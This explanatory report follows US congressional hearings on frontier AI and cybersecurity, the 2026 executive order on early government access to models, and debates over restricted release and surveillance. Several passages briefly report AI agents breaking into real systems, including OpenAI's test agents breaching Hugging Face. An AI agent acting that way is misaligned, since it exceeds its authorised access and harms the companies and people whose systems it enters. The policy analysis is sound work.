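# Congressional hearings on frontier AI and cybersecurity: what witnesses asked for and what became of it

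## How congressional hearings work and which ones have dealt with frontier AI and cybersecurity

The US Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, which usually learn about a subject by holding hearings, where invited witnesses make statements and answer members' questions. Since December 2025, House and Senate committees have held a series of hearings on AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software, and on AI systems that have broken into real computers. Developers, security companies, model evaluators, lawyers and a civil-liberties group have testified about what they thought the government should do. Their proposals are not binding, and become rules only if someone with the power to make rules takes them up.

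A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that has held two of these hearings, one jointly with another subcommittee. He described agents as "software that plans and acts on its own across our networks" in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

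A *zero-day vulnerability* is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. Ogles told his subcommittee that finding a serious one in widely used software took skilled researchers months until recently, and that models can now do it on their own. *Critical infrastructure* means the sectors on which security and the economy depend, such as power, water, banking and health care. The lead civilian agency for its cybersecurity is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Among other things, CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Members of Congress also use "CISA 2015" to mean the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a law that shares the agency's initials.

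### Who calls a hearing and who gets to speak

The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the chamber's majority party, decides to hold a hearing and sets its subject and date. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, an older guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, sorts hearings by purpose. Legislative hearings examine a bill or an issue that may lead to one; oversight hearings review how well officials carry out existing law; investigative hearings look into suspected wrongdoing. A hearing can serve more than one of these purposes.

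The hearings on AI and cybersecurity have mostly examined general issues rather than particular bills. Ogles opened the 17 December 2025 hearing by saying that its purpose was to examine how advances in AI, quantum computing and cloud technology were changing security. Representative Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, who chaired the other subcommittee in the room, called the day "such an exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts", according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. Members at such hearings may be open to a witness's proposals, but they have no bill text to add them to.

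Nobody has a right to testify. Committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them, and the chair then sends a letter of invitation stating the subject, the date and any limit on speaking time. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that a committee may invite only people with a particular point of view. The share of witnesses who favor a policy is therefore a poor measure of its support among experts.

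Under the minority witness rule, a majority of a committee's minority-party members can demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses of their choosing, provided that they ask the chair before the hearing ends. The House has had the rule since the early 1970s, and the Senate has a similar one for every committee except Appropriations. Members rarely invoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes it as a "backstop" because the majority normally agrees to invite some of the minority's witnesses rather than face an extra day. Even on a day that the minority has forced, the chair sets the time and place, and the committee can refuse testimony that strays from the announced subject, so the minority cannot use the rule to turn a hearing on AI agents into one on chip exports.

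Most people invited to testify accept, since it lets them present their views publicly. If someone declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. In some committees the chair can do this alone or with the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), while others require a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), House committees seldom issue subpoenas, and when they do, it is usually for an investigation. In practice, then, a company's chief executive can decline to testify at an ordinary policy hearing.

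### Testimony, questions and the printed record

A witness normally submits a written statement before the hearing and reads a short version aloud on the day. Under Senate rules, the statement is due at least one day ahead, but many committees want it two or three days ahead. Committees seldom limit the statement's length, according to the paper on testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. Detailed proposals therefore tend to appear in the written testimony, and someone who only watches the video can miss them. House rules also require witnesses from outside government to attach a curriculum vitae and disclose recent federal grants.

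Members then question the witnesses. In the House, each member has five minutes per witness, though committees can allow longer. The Senate has no such chamber-wide rule, but several of its committees have adopted one. Members of the two parties commonly take turns in order of seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival. Staff often draft the questions. Five minutes is short for a technical subject, so a member who wants a witness to commit to a position has to reach that question quickly. The hearing of 17 December 2025, attended by thirteen members, lasted a little over two and a half hours, including opening statements and questions to four witnesses.

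After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions for the record on matters that did not fit into the session. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the printed record of the December hearing, contains seven of these questions and their answers in an appendix. All seven came from Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia. The committee's letter to one witness, Eddy Zervigon, who runs an encryption company, was dated 12 February 2026, eight weeks after he testified. Written answers deserve as much attention as the oral exchange because witnesses have time to prepare them, often with colleagues, and can include recommendations that nobody had time to discuss at the hearing.

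A hearing's printed record contains the transcript, the prepared statements, the written questions and anything else the committee chooses to include. It takes months to appear, and House committees do not have to print one. Senate committees must put a transcript or recording of an open session online within 21 business days. Most of them also post the witnesses' statements soon after a hearing, but the U.S. Senate warns on its website that these often leave out the questions and answers. Until a committee prints its record, readers depend on video and unofficial transcripts. Hendrix (2026) published one such transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* three days after the hearing of 4 June 2026, cautioning that it might contain small errors.

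### Markups, votes and closed briefings

Committee members vote on policy at a *markup*, not at a hearing. At a markup, the committee goes through a bill, votes on changes to its wording and decides whether to report it to the full chamber. A reported bill usually comes with a written explanation, and the chamber may then hold a floor vote. A hearing does not always lead to a markup. A committee can also mark up a bill without having held a hearing on it, although the Congressional Research Service calls that the exception.

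A *closed briefing* is like a hearing in that outsiders explain a subject and answer questions, but it is private and leaves no public transcript. Two such briefings preceded the public hearings on the newest models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) first reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff in separate classified sessions on 23 April 2026 about their new models with strong cyber abilities. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview from general release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious flaws, while OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. OpenAI said it gave several briefings to House and Senate committees that week, including this one.

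Anthropic returned on 13 May, this time to brief members as well as staff. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, members watched a live demonstration of Mythos identifying software flaws and reasoning through them. Ogles could not attend but told the outlet he was planning a public hearing related to the model. His subcommittee held a public hearing on frontier models three weeks later, and Anthropic was not among the witnesses.

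Public accounts of these sessions come from the companies and from attendees, mostly unnamed, all of whom have reasons to describe them favourably. This limits what anyone can learn from testimony. If a developer asked for something in April 2026 and a member later put it into a bill, the hearing record would not show the connection, and a reader might credit a witness who made the same point in public in June.

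Committees can also hold a *roundtable*, a less formal discussion that may be public or private. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes one that a House Oversight subcommittee held in April with AI executives and academics. Members of both parties spoke of their fears about the technology, and several had Mythos in mind. Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, has hosted a series of private roundtables with technology executives.

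### From a request to a rule

The most familiar way to act on a witness's request is through a *bill*, which only a member of Congress can introduce. The chamber's leadership then refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. Most bills go no further, because committees act on only a minority of those they receive. If a House committee favours a bill, it may ask the agencies concerned for comment, hold hearings, mark up the text and report it to the full House. The House and the Senate must then both pass the same wording, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

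Bills also face a deadline, because any that have not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapse. The present Congress, the 119th, ends in January 2027. Even a bill that the House passes unanimously can lapse, as one by Ogles did in the previous Congress. It would set up a task force under CISA and the FBI to deal with hackers backed by the Chinese state. Ogles had to reintroduce it. His committee approved it again in April 2025, and the House passed it a second time that November.

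Supporters of a small measure often try to attach it to a larger bill. Their favourite is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to add provisions that might never get a vote of their own, including some that have little to do with defence. Whether a provision stays in then depends on the leaders of the armed services committees, who negotiate the final text.

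*Appropriations* are a separate step. A statute can create a programme, and even name a sum for it, but an agency cannot spend the money until an appropriations law provides it. Congress is supposed to pass these laws every year. A witness who asks for more staff at a testing centre may therefore need Congress to act twice. The appropriations committees can also attach instructions to the money, in the law itself or in the accompanying reports. Agencies usually follow the instructions in the reports, although these do not have the force of statute.

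Some requests need no new law. The president can issue an *executive order*, which directs federal agencies to do things that the Constitution or existing statutes already allow. An order takes effect quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, and it cannot by itself impose duties on private companies that no statute supports. If a statute gives it the authority, an agency can also write a *regulation*, which binds companies. The agency normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments before it issues the final text, and this can take years. Companies can also make *voluntary commitments*, which may closely resemble rules on paper but which the government has no general power to enforce.

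Timing does not prove influence in any of these cases. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, two days before Ogles held his hearing on the same subject, so testimony at that hearing cannot have shaped the order. Closed briefings or testimony from December 2025 could conceivably have influenced it.

### The hearings

Congress heard from the heads of the leading AI developers before cybersecurity became the main concern. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to the same subcommittee that July.

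The table gives the main hearings since then that have dealt with frontier AI and cybersecurity together. It is not exhaustive.

| Date | Committee | Trigger or occasion | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | House Homeland Security, two subcommittees jointly | A Chinese espionage campaign that used Anthropic's model Claude | Logan Graham (Anthropic); Royal Hansen (Google); Eddy Zervigon (Quantum XChange, encryption); Michael Coates (Seven Hill Ventures, investment) |
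| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | Models that find unknown flaws on their own; the executive order of that week | Sandra Joyce (Google); Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum, an industry body); Jack Cable (Corridor, software security); Matthew Guariglia (Electronic Frontier Foundation, civil liberties) |
| 22 July 2026 | House Energy and Commerce, communications subcommittee | A general review of communications networks | On AI: Lindsay Gorman, former White House technology adviser |
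| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Attacks by AI agents, among them the break-in at Hugging Face | Chris Painter (METR, model evaluation); Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research, model evaluation); Paul Ohm (Georgetown University, law); Kurt Gaudette (Dragos, industrial cybersecurity) |
| 2 December 2026 | House Oversight, cybersecurity subcommittee | Half a year of break-ins by AI agents | Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute, technology policy); Morgan Plummer (Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI policy); Nicholas Leiserson (Institute for Security and Technology); Sam Rubin (Palo Alto Networks, cybersecurity) |
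| 10 December 2026 (scheduled) | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | Readiness for a major incident; risks to encryption | Rob Lee (Dragos); Stacy O'Mara (Armadin, cybersecurity); Tatyana Bolton (Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, industry group); Aya Ibrahim (AI Now Institute, research) |

The December 2025 hearing had the clearest trigger. Three Republican chairmen wrote to Anthropic, Google and Quantum XChange on 26 November, three weeks before the hearing, and cited Anthropic's disclosure of the espionage campaign as the reason. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) summarises the letters. The chairmen also asked about quantum computing, because an attacker can collect encrypted data now and hope to decrypt it later, and a good part of the session went to that subject instead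 of AI.

By June the concern had moved from people who misuse a model to what the models could do. The 4 June hearing also covered coding tools and the spread of Chinese models, so each of its four witnesses had a rather different subject. In July the communications subcommittee's agenda was broader still, covering AI and cybersecurity, drones, rural broadband and illegal robocalls. Gorman was the witness it had asked to speak on AI. This was hardly a hearing on frontier AI, but members did ask her how critical infrastructure operators should respond to attackers who use it.

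The Senate hearing of 30 September was the first of these hearings to focus entirely on AI agents as attackers, as its title in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* shows. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The subcommittee invited Altman, who did not attend. Painter's organisation, METR, had investigated the break-in at OpenAI's invitation, so members could question someone with direct knowledge of it, but not the company responsible.

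The House Oversight subcommittee chaired by Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina met on 2 December, about a month after the midterm elections. The witnesses came from policy groups and a security company, and again none came from a developer (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Democrats used the hearing to promise investigations of AI companies from January (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). As of early December, the hearing scheduled for the 10th had not yet taken place. The notice in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* named the four witnesses, but the committee had not yet posted any testimony.

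None of the people in the table held a federal government post when they testified or, for the December panel, when the committee announced them, so they did not include the officials who would have to carry out many of the requests. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, did testify before a House subcommittee in January 2026, but *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) describes a session about the administration's general AI strategy and its dispute with the states over regulation. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, pressed the administration on AI safety and security in a letter. They addressed it to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had just put in charge of AI policy (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around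 AI safety, security*). A letter can be more precise than five minutes of questioning at a hearing, but its recipients do not have to answer in public, and other members do not get to follow up.

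## Access to the strongest models for defenders and government

A software maker can use a model that finds zero-day vulnerabilities to fix flaws before anybody exploits them, but an attacker can use the same model to break in. Witnesses in June and December 2026 therefore argued that defenders should get the strongest models first, and that federal agencies and small operators of critical infrastructure needed more help to defend themselves with AI. President Trump adopted much of this in an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order places duties on agencies but lets developers decline to participate, and it provides no new money for the small operators it mentions.

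### The argument for a head start

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum made the fullest case for giving defenders access to the strongest models at the House Homeland Security hearing of 4 June. He wrote that letting defenders use advanced cyber capabilities first is "one of the most effective responses" to AI-enabled threats (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

Meserole argued from the pace of progress that the newest models were on trend and should have surprised nobody. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a common open-source database. The following spring, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-day vulnerabilities with the leading models of the time, and by that August Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20. Mythos, the Anthropic model that members of Congress saw demonstrated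 in May 2026, was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. If Meserole is right, any head start is temporary, because other developers will soon reach the same level.

Meserole said that skilled attackers used to ignore many small water companies, clinics and town governments because breaking into them was not worth the effort. AI reduces that effort by automating more of an attack, and these targets have weak defences and outdated procedures. Defenders can use the same abilities to search their own systems for flaws and write patches, pick out real intrusions from many alerts, and check new code as programmers write it. On his account, the outcome depends a good deal on whether attackers or defenders start using these abilities first.

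Two of the forum's six member companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, run the access programmes that Meserole praised. He told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures because the forum has a policy against lobbying. He did not ask Congress to pass anything, but he did urge policymakers to build on existing channels between industry and government, which he thought would be faster than setting up new institutions.

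Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, expected defenders to do well eventually but warned that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term" (Joyce, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Her group had recently caught criminals who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit and planned to use it on a mass scale. Google and the software's maker patched the flaw in time. This was the only confirmed case she knew of, though she assumed states had done the same.

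Joyce also testified that attackers had found flaws with less capable models by connecting them to a purpose-built *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Withholding the best model does not stop this, so the case for giving defenders a head start has to rest mainly on how much that model helps them, and less on denying it to attackers.

### How restricted release works

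Developers had begun giving defenders preferential access to their models before the idea came up in the public hearings. In a *restricted release*, a developer that finds dangerous abilities in a new model gives only selected users access to the model or to its full abilities. Those users search for flaws in software they make or depend on, report them to whoever can fix them, and try to get patches installed before similar models spread.

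Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It chooses the participants, and no one else can use the model. Representative Ogles told his subcommittee in an opening statement carried by EIN Presswire that "roughly fifty large companies" had received the most advanced model so that they could find and fix flaws before adversaries did.

OpenAI introduced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It has preferred a tiered release, in which users it trusts more can do more. Meserole said the two programmes both aim to help trusted security practitioners find and repair vulnerabilities faster, to improve the tools for responding to incidents, and to make advanced abilities available for public-interest and critical infrastructure work. He gave no entry criteria for either programme in his testimony.

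It makes sense to begin with large companies because a flaw in a major operating system or browser affects millions of customers. One repair by the maker protects everyone who installs the update, including small organisations that have never heard of Glasswing. But this approach has limits. Joyce wrote in her testimony that many real attacks exploit how an organisation has set up its networks, permissions and accounts, rather than an isolated error in the code. A software maker scanning its own product will not see those mistakes. Also, by June software makers had fixed only a small share of the flaws that Mythos had found.

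The head start may also be short. Jack Cable of the security company Corridor told the June hearing that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were only a few months behind the frontier, according to the political news service Legis1. By November the Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* had described a rise in AI-enabled attacks driven by publicly available models and named one, ARTEX.

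Defensive use had grown by then as well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported that in October AI tools had found a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The flaw was so serious that many sites, including some government sites, went offline while their owners fixed it. Less than a month later, AI found another flaw in Java, which most federal agencies and Fortune 500 companies use. Some of the outages that hit banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) in mid-November came from installing many urgent patches in quick succession. Cato argued that these outages were preferable to the attacks they may have prevented. That seems right, but a rural clinic may not have engineers on call to restore a failed system, as large banks do.

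### Agencies and small operators

The Oversight Committee's hearing of 2 December dealt more with using AI tools than with obtaining the best model. *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (House Oversight Committee, 2026) describes it as a joint session of two subcommittees. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks said that organisations increasingly knew about AI-based defence but too few had adopted it. He was referring to security operations centres, the teams that watch a network for signs of intrusion. "There's just too much data, and it's moving too fast for humans alone," he told members, according to White. He wanted these teams to use AI that finds an intruder and contains the attack automatically.

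Rubin works for a company that sells security products and responds to break-ins, so he has direct knowledge of the problem and a commercial interest in the remedy. The same goes for Joyce, whose written statement describes a Google framework for automated defence. Their claims about speed are still plausible. Joyce reported that attackers now use AI to exploit newly announced flaws before anyone can apply the patch, and that agents move quickly once inside a network. A team that takes a day to read an alert will be too late to stop such an attack.

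Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended at the same hearing that Congress expand government agencies' access to AI cybersecurity tools. Recent breaches gave federal agencies reason to want them. In December, FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reported that the Treasury's financial crimes unit had just taken systems offline after an intruder got into part of them, and that the CIA and FBI had also been breached. Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, proposed a fund to help agencies quickly pay for small trials of defensive AI, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. He also said that agencies still neglected basic security, a problem that AI models will not fix for them.

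Access alone would not be enough for small operators. If a developer gave Mythos to a water utility with one part-time computer technician, the model might return thousands of flaws. The technician would have to work out which ones an attacker could reach, obtain or write the patches, test them, and install them without interrupting the water supply. Joyce warned that an unsorted list of that length soon tires even a proper security team.

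Joyce proposed automating the whole sequence. In Google's framework, AI agents map an organisation's systems and simulate attacks on them. They then rank the flaws by whether an intruder could exploit them and how much damage that would do, write, test and apply patches, and finally monitor for intrusions that got through. This would save a great deal of labour, but somebody at the utility has to trust the system enough to let it change working equipment. Joyce's statement does not discuss the pumps and control systems of a water plant, where a bad patch can have physical consequences.

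Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology thought that the government "needs to stand in" for the many organisations that lack the resources to respond. He wanted more than tools, and in his statement, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". That costs money, and spending on security has long been politically difficult. Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, told a panel on the day of the hearing, "It is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses." MeriTalk reported her as saying that House Democrats would try to reverse cuts at federal agencies and speed up the hiring of cybersecurity staff after taking control in January.

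### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives. Trump signed the final version two days before Meserole, Joyce and the other June witnesses testified.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 30 days for most of the work on defending computer systems and 60 days to arrange early access to new models.

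| Deadline | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | Committee on National Security Systems; Secretary of War | Give priority to defending national security systems and the War Department's own networks |
| 2 July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems; expand services that support AI-based defence; help agencies, states, localities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools |
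| 2 July 2026 | Treasury Secretary, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches |
| 2 July 2026 | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether existing grants can support applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities |
| 1 August 2026 | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force |
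| 1 August 2026 | Treasury Secretary, with the NSA and CISA | Develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary access framework |

The classified tests, which the order calls a benchmarking process, measure how capable a model is at advanced cyber tasks. Agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST, the national standards institute. The NSA is expert at breaking into computers, so it can judge a model's abilities well. Keeping the tests secret may also stop developers from training their models to pass them, but it prevents outsiders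 from checking whether the threshold is reasonable or whether the NSA applies it evenly.

A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify. If it is, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure. Under the order's wording, the government gets access first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else. Some press accounts differ on the 30 days. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, for example, describes them as the period just before the model's public release.

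This is restricted release, with the government getting access first. The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum at either stage, so a developer could offer two days and stay within the framework, and nothing guarantees the trusted partners any lead over the public. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that the order also has no criteria for choosing these partners. Under a separate clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

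CISA's task under the order includes helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". This comes closer to what small operators need than anything in the June testimony on Glasswing or Trusted Access for Cyber. But the order depends on money that Congress has already provided, and a hospital that asks CISA for help and gets none has no legal claim under it. The search for grant money covers applicants who are developing tools to detect flaws, which would help a security start-up more than a hospital that needs someone to install patches.

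The defender-access request thus produced a rule that requires agencies to build and offer the framework but leaves participation voluntary for developers. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that had agreed in May, before the order existed, to give the government access to models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

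On 4 June, Ogles promised to watch how CISA carried out its part, especially whether it used early access to models to produce practical guidance and repairs for infrastructure operators. Both deadlines passed during the summer. There is only indirect public evidence of how widely the tools have spread since. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee in December that the Fed worked closely with the financial sector to understand the sector's use of AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities. Plummer's recommendation that month suggests that at least one witness thought agencies themselves still had too little access. Neither statement shows whether the NSA has designated any covered models. Because the benchmarking is classified, it could be in regular use with little public sign.

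### Is a voluntary scheme enough?

Democrats on the June panel thought the order was too weak. Representative Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island said large financial institutions had told him privately that Anthropic's model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in their systems. He asked of the developers of such models, "What's to stop them from just selling it to the highest bidder?" The order would not stop them. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, and another company could decide not to restrict a similar model. Magaziner raised the possibility of a law requiring the vetting, and noted drafts that would assign it to the Commerce Department, the Treasury or CISA.

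Plummer's organisation made a similar argument after the summer's attacks by AI agents. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord later that month, but it is also voluntary, as WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported.

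Supporters of the voluntary approach have replied that mandatory rules would slow everything down. The order's opening section attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. According to Johnson, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said on 2 December that if a rule takes two or three years to develop, the technology may have changed completely by the time the rule takes effect. The order, by contrast, gave agencies 60 days. Since an order cannot bind companies without a statute behind it, complaints that the scheme is voluntary should be directed mainly at Congress.

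Burlison's warning is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute and let an agency revise them, but it does not address Magaziner's worry about a company that refuses to take part. A short law could require developers to give the government access before release and leave the tests to officials, much as the order does now. That would protect the head start from an uncooperative American company, but it would do little about capable models that foreign developers publish openly. Given Cable's estimate that those models lag by a few months, compulsory access could not make the head start much longer.

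Democrats will be able to bring such a bill to a vote in the next Congress. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of enough to override a veto, so a compulsory scheme would require either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

### Limits on the government's own use

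Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, raised a different worry about the order at the June hearing. He said the real question was how to "rein in the agencies that would unleash AI on the American public". Legis1 summarizes his testimony.

He objected first to what he called a "tiered regime", in which companies in good standing with the administration would get the best security tools and others would not. The text partly supports this objection, since officials help choose the trusted partners and no published criteria constrain them. The objection does not depend on showing that the administration had played favourites, because an excluded company would still have no standard to point to, and one hoping to be included would still have a reason not to criticise the government.

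Guariglia also warned of *zero-day hoarding*. An agency that uses AI to find a flaw in critical infrastructure may keep it secret to exploit later for surveillance. His example was EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool built on a flaw in Microsoft Windows. After it leaked in 2017, criminals and foreign states used it against hospitals and businesses around the world. A model that finds flaws in bulk would give an agency many more flaws to hoard.

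The order partly addresses Guariglia's concern about hoarding flaws. The Treasury's clearinghouse is supposed to find and confirm flaws and get patches distributed, and an agency that took this seriously would disclose most of what it found. But the order does not require agencies to report every flaw to the software's maker, and it gives the NSA a part in both the clearinghouse and the early testing of models. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it has reasons to leave some flaws unpatched. Judging by the rules alone, the concern therefore seems well founded, whatever the agencies have done in practice.

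Guariglia pointed to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In doing so, the agencies also collect messages to and from Americans. Guariglia argued that Congress had not written the law to protect Americans from surveillance amplified by AI. Sifting a vast collection of messages once took many analysts, which limited how much agencies could examine. He asked members to regard American models with the same suspicion as Chinese ones as long as the country lacked consumer privacy laws and tighter limits on surveillance.

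Republicans on the panel showed little interest in that comparison. Ogles worried about a Chinese state hacker with one of these models, and he argued that "the federal government cannot be the last to understand what they can do". Limits on government use would be compatible with that goal, because an agency can test a model's hacking abilities without running it on Americans' messages. The order allows conditions on how the government uses a model it receives early, but it lists them with confidentiality and intellectual property, as protections to accompany a developer's model. It includes no such protections for people whose messages an agency might search. Burlison called for stronger federal privacy protection in December, but he was talking about data collection by AI developers.

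Magaziner and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez of Illinois, both took up Guariglia's points about Section 702. Those points are in some tension with the demand for compulsory access, which would give the government more powerful models. Much would depend on which agency received them. The drafts Magaziner mentioned would place the vetting in civilian departments. A law that also kept the models from intelligence agencies, or required officials to disclose the flaws they found, could meet part of Guariglia's objection, but it would leave Section 702 unchanged.

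## Preventing security flaws in newly written code

Access to the strongest models helps defenders find flaws in software that people already use. At the hearing of 4 June 2026, Jack Cable of Corridor asked Congress to address flaws in the code that programmers and AI agents are writing now. He wanted Congress to let federal agencies and their contractors use AI coding tools, provided the tools have guardrails that "prevent entire classes of vulnerabilities from being introduced". Cable wrote that stopping flaws while an agent is generating the code is "the single highest-leverage step".

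Before founding Corridor, Cable helped build CISA's Secure by Design initiative. *Secure by design* means building software so that whole classes of flaws cannot occur, instead of patching flaws one by one. Corridor guides coding agents towards secure code and reviews what they write, so a federal requirement of this kind would probably bring it customers.

### What a class of flaws is

Cable traced one class of flaw, the buffer overflow, back to 1972. It occurs when a program copies more data into a buffer, a block of memory set aside to hold data, than the buffer can hold. The surplus overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses the surplus carefully can sometimes make the computer run the attacker's own instructions. Anthropic's models recently found an overflow in OpenSC, a program for smart cards, which copied text of any length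 into a 32-byte buffer. They found another in NSS, Firefox's encryption library, which had room for 22 items where 23 could arrive.

A programmer can fix either flaw by adding a check on length. In C and C++, which much of the world's older software is written in, programmers have to remember to add that check every time. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python check automatically, so an oversized write causes an error instead of giving an attacker a way in.

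Once the period for private repair has ended, Anthropic publishes a list of the flaws its models have found. About two thirds of the 95 or so entries with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw, are overflows or other memory errors. Memory-safe languages would have prevented most of these, but not all. Rust, for example, lets programmers suspend some of its checks, and the list includes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, which Amazon wrote in Rust.

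The remaining third need other measures. One flaw, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. The library checked certificates incorrectly, a mistake programmers can make in any language. Another common class is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by using a library that always keeps commands and data separate. A guardrail for a coding agent might therefore forbid C in new components, require such a library, or reject code that fails a scan. Cable's testimony does not specify which of these the law should require.

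### The backlog of unpatched flaws

Cable argued that "we will not be able to patch our way out". He said that only 6 percent of the more than 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed to software maintainers had a fix by 22 May. His figure comes from Anthropic's public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list at the time, gives the exact numbers copied from the dashboard. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed in 281 open-source projects.

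By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12 percent. That share had doubled in just over five months, but the number of flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

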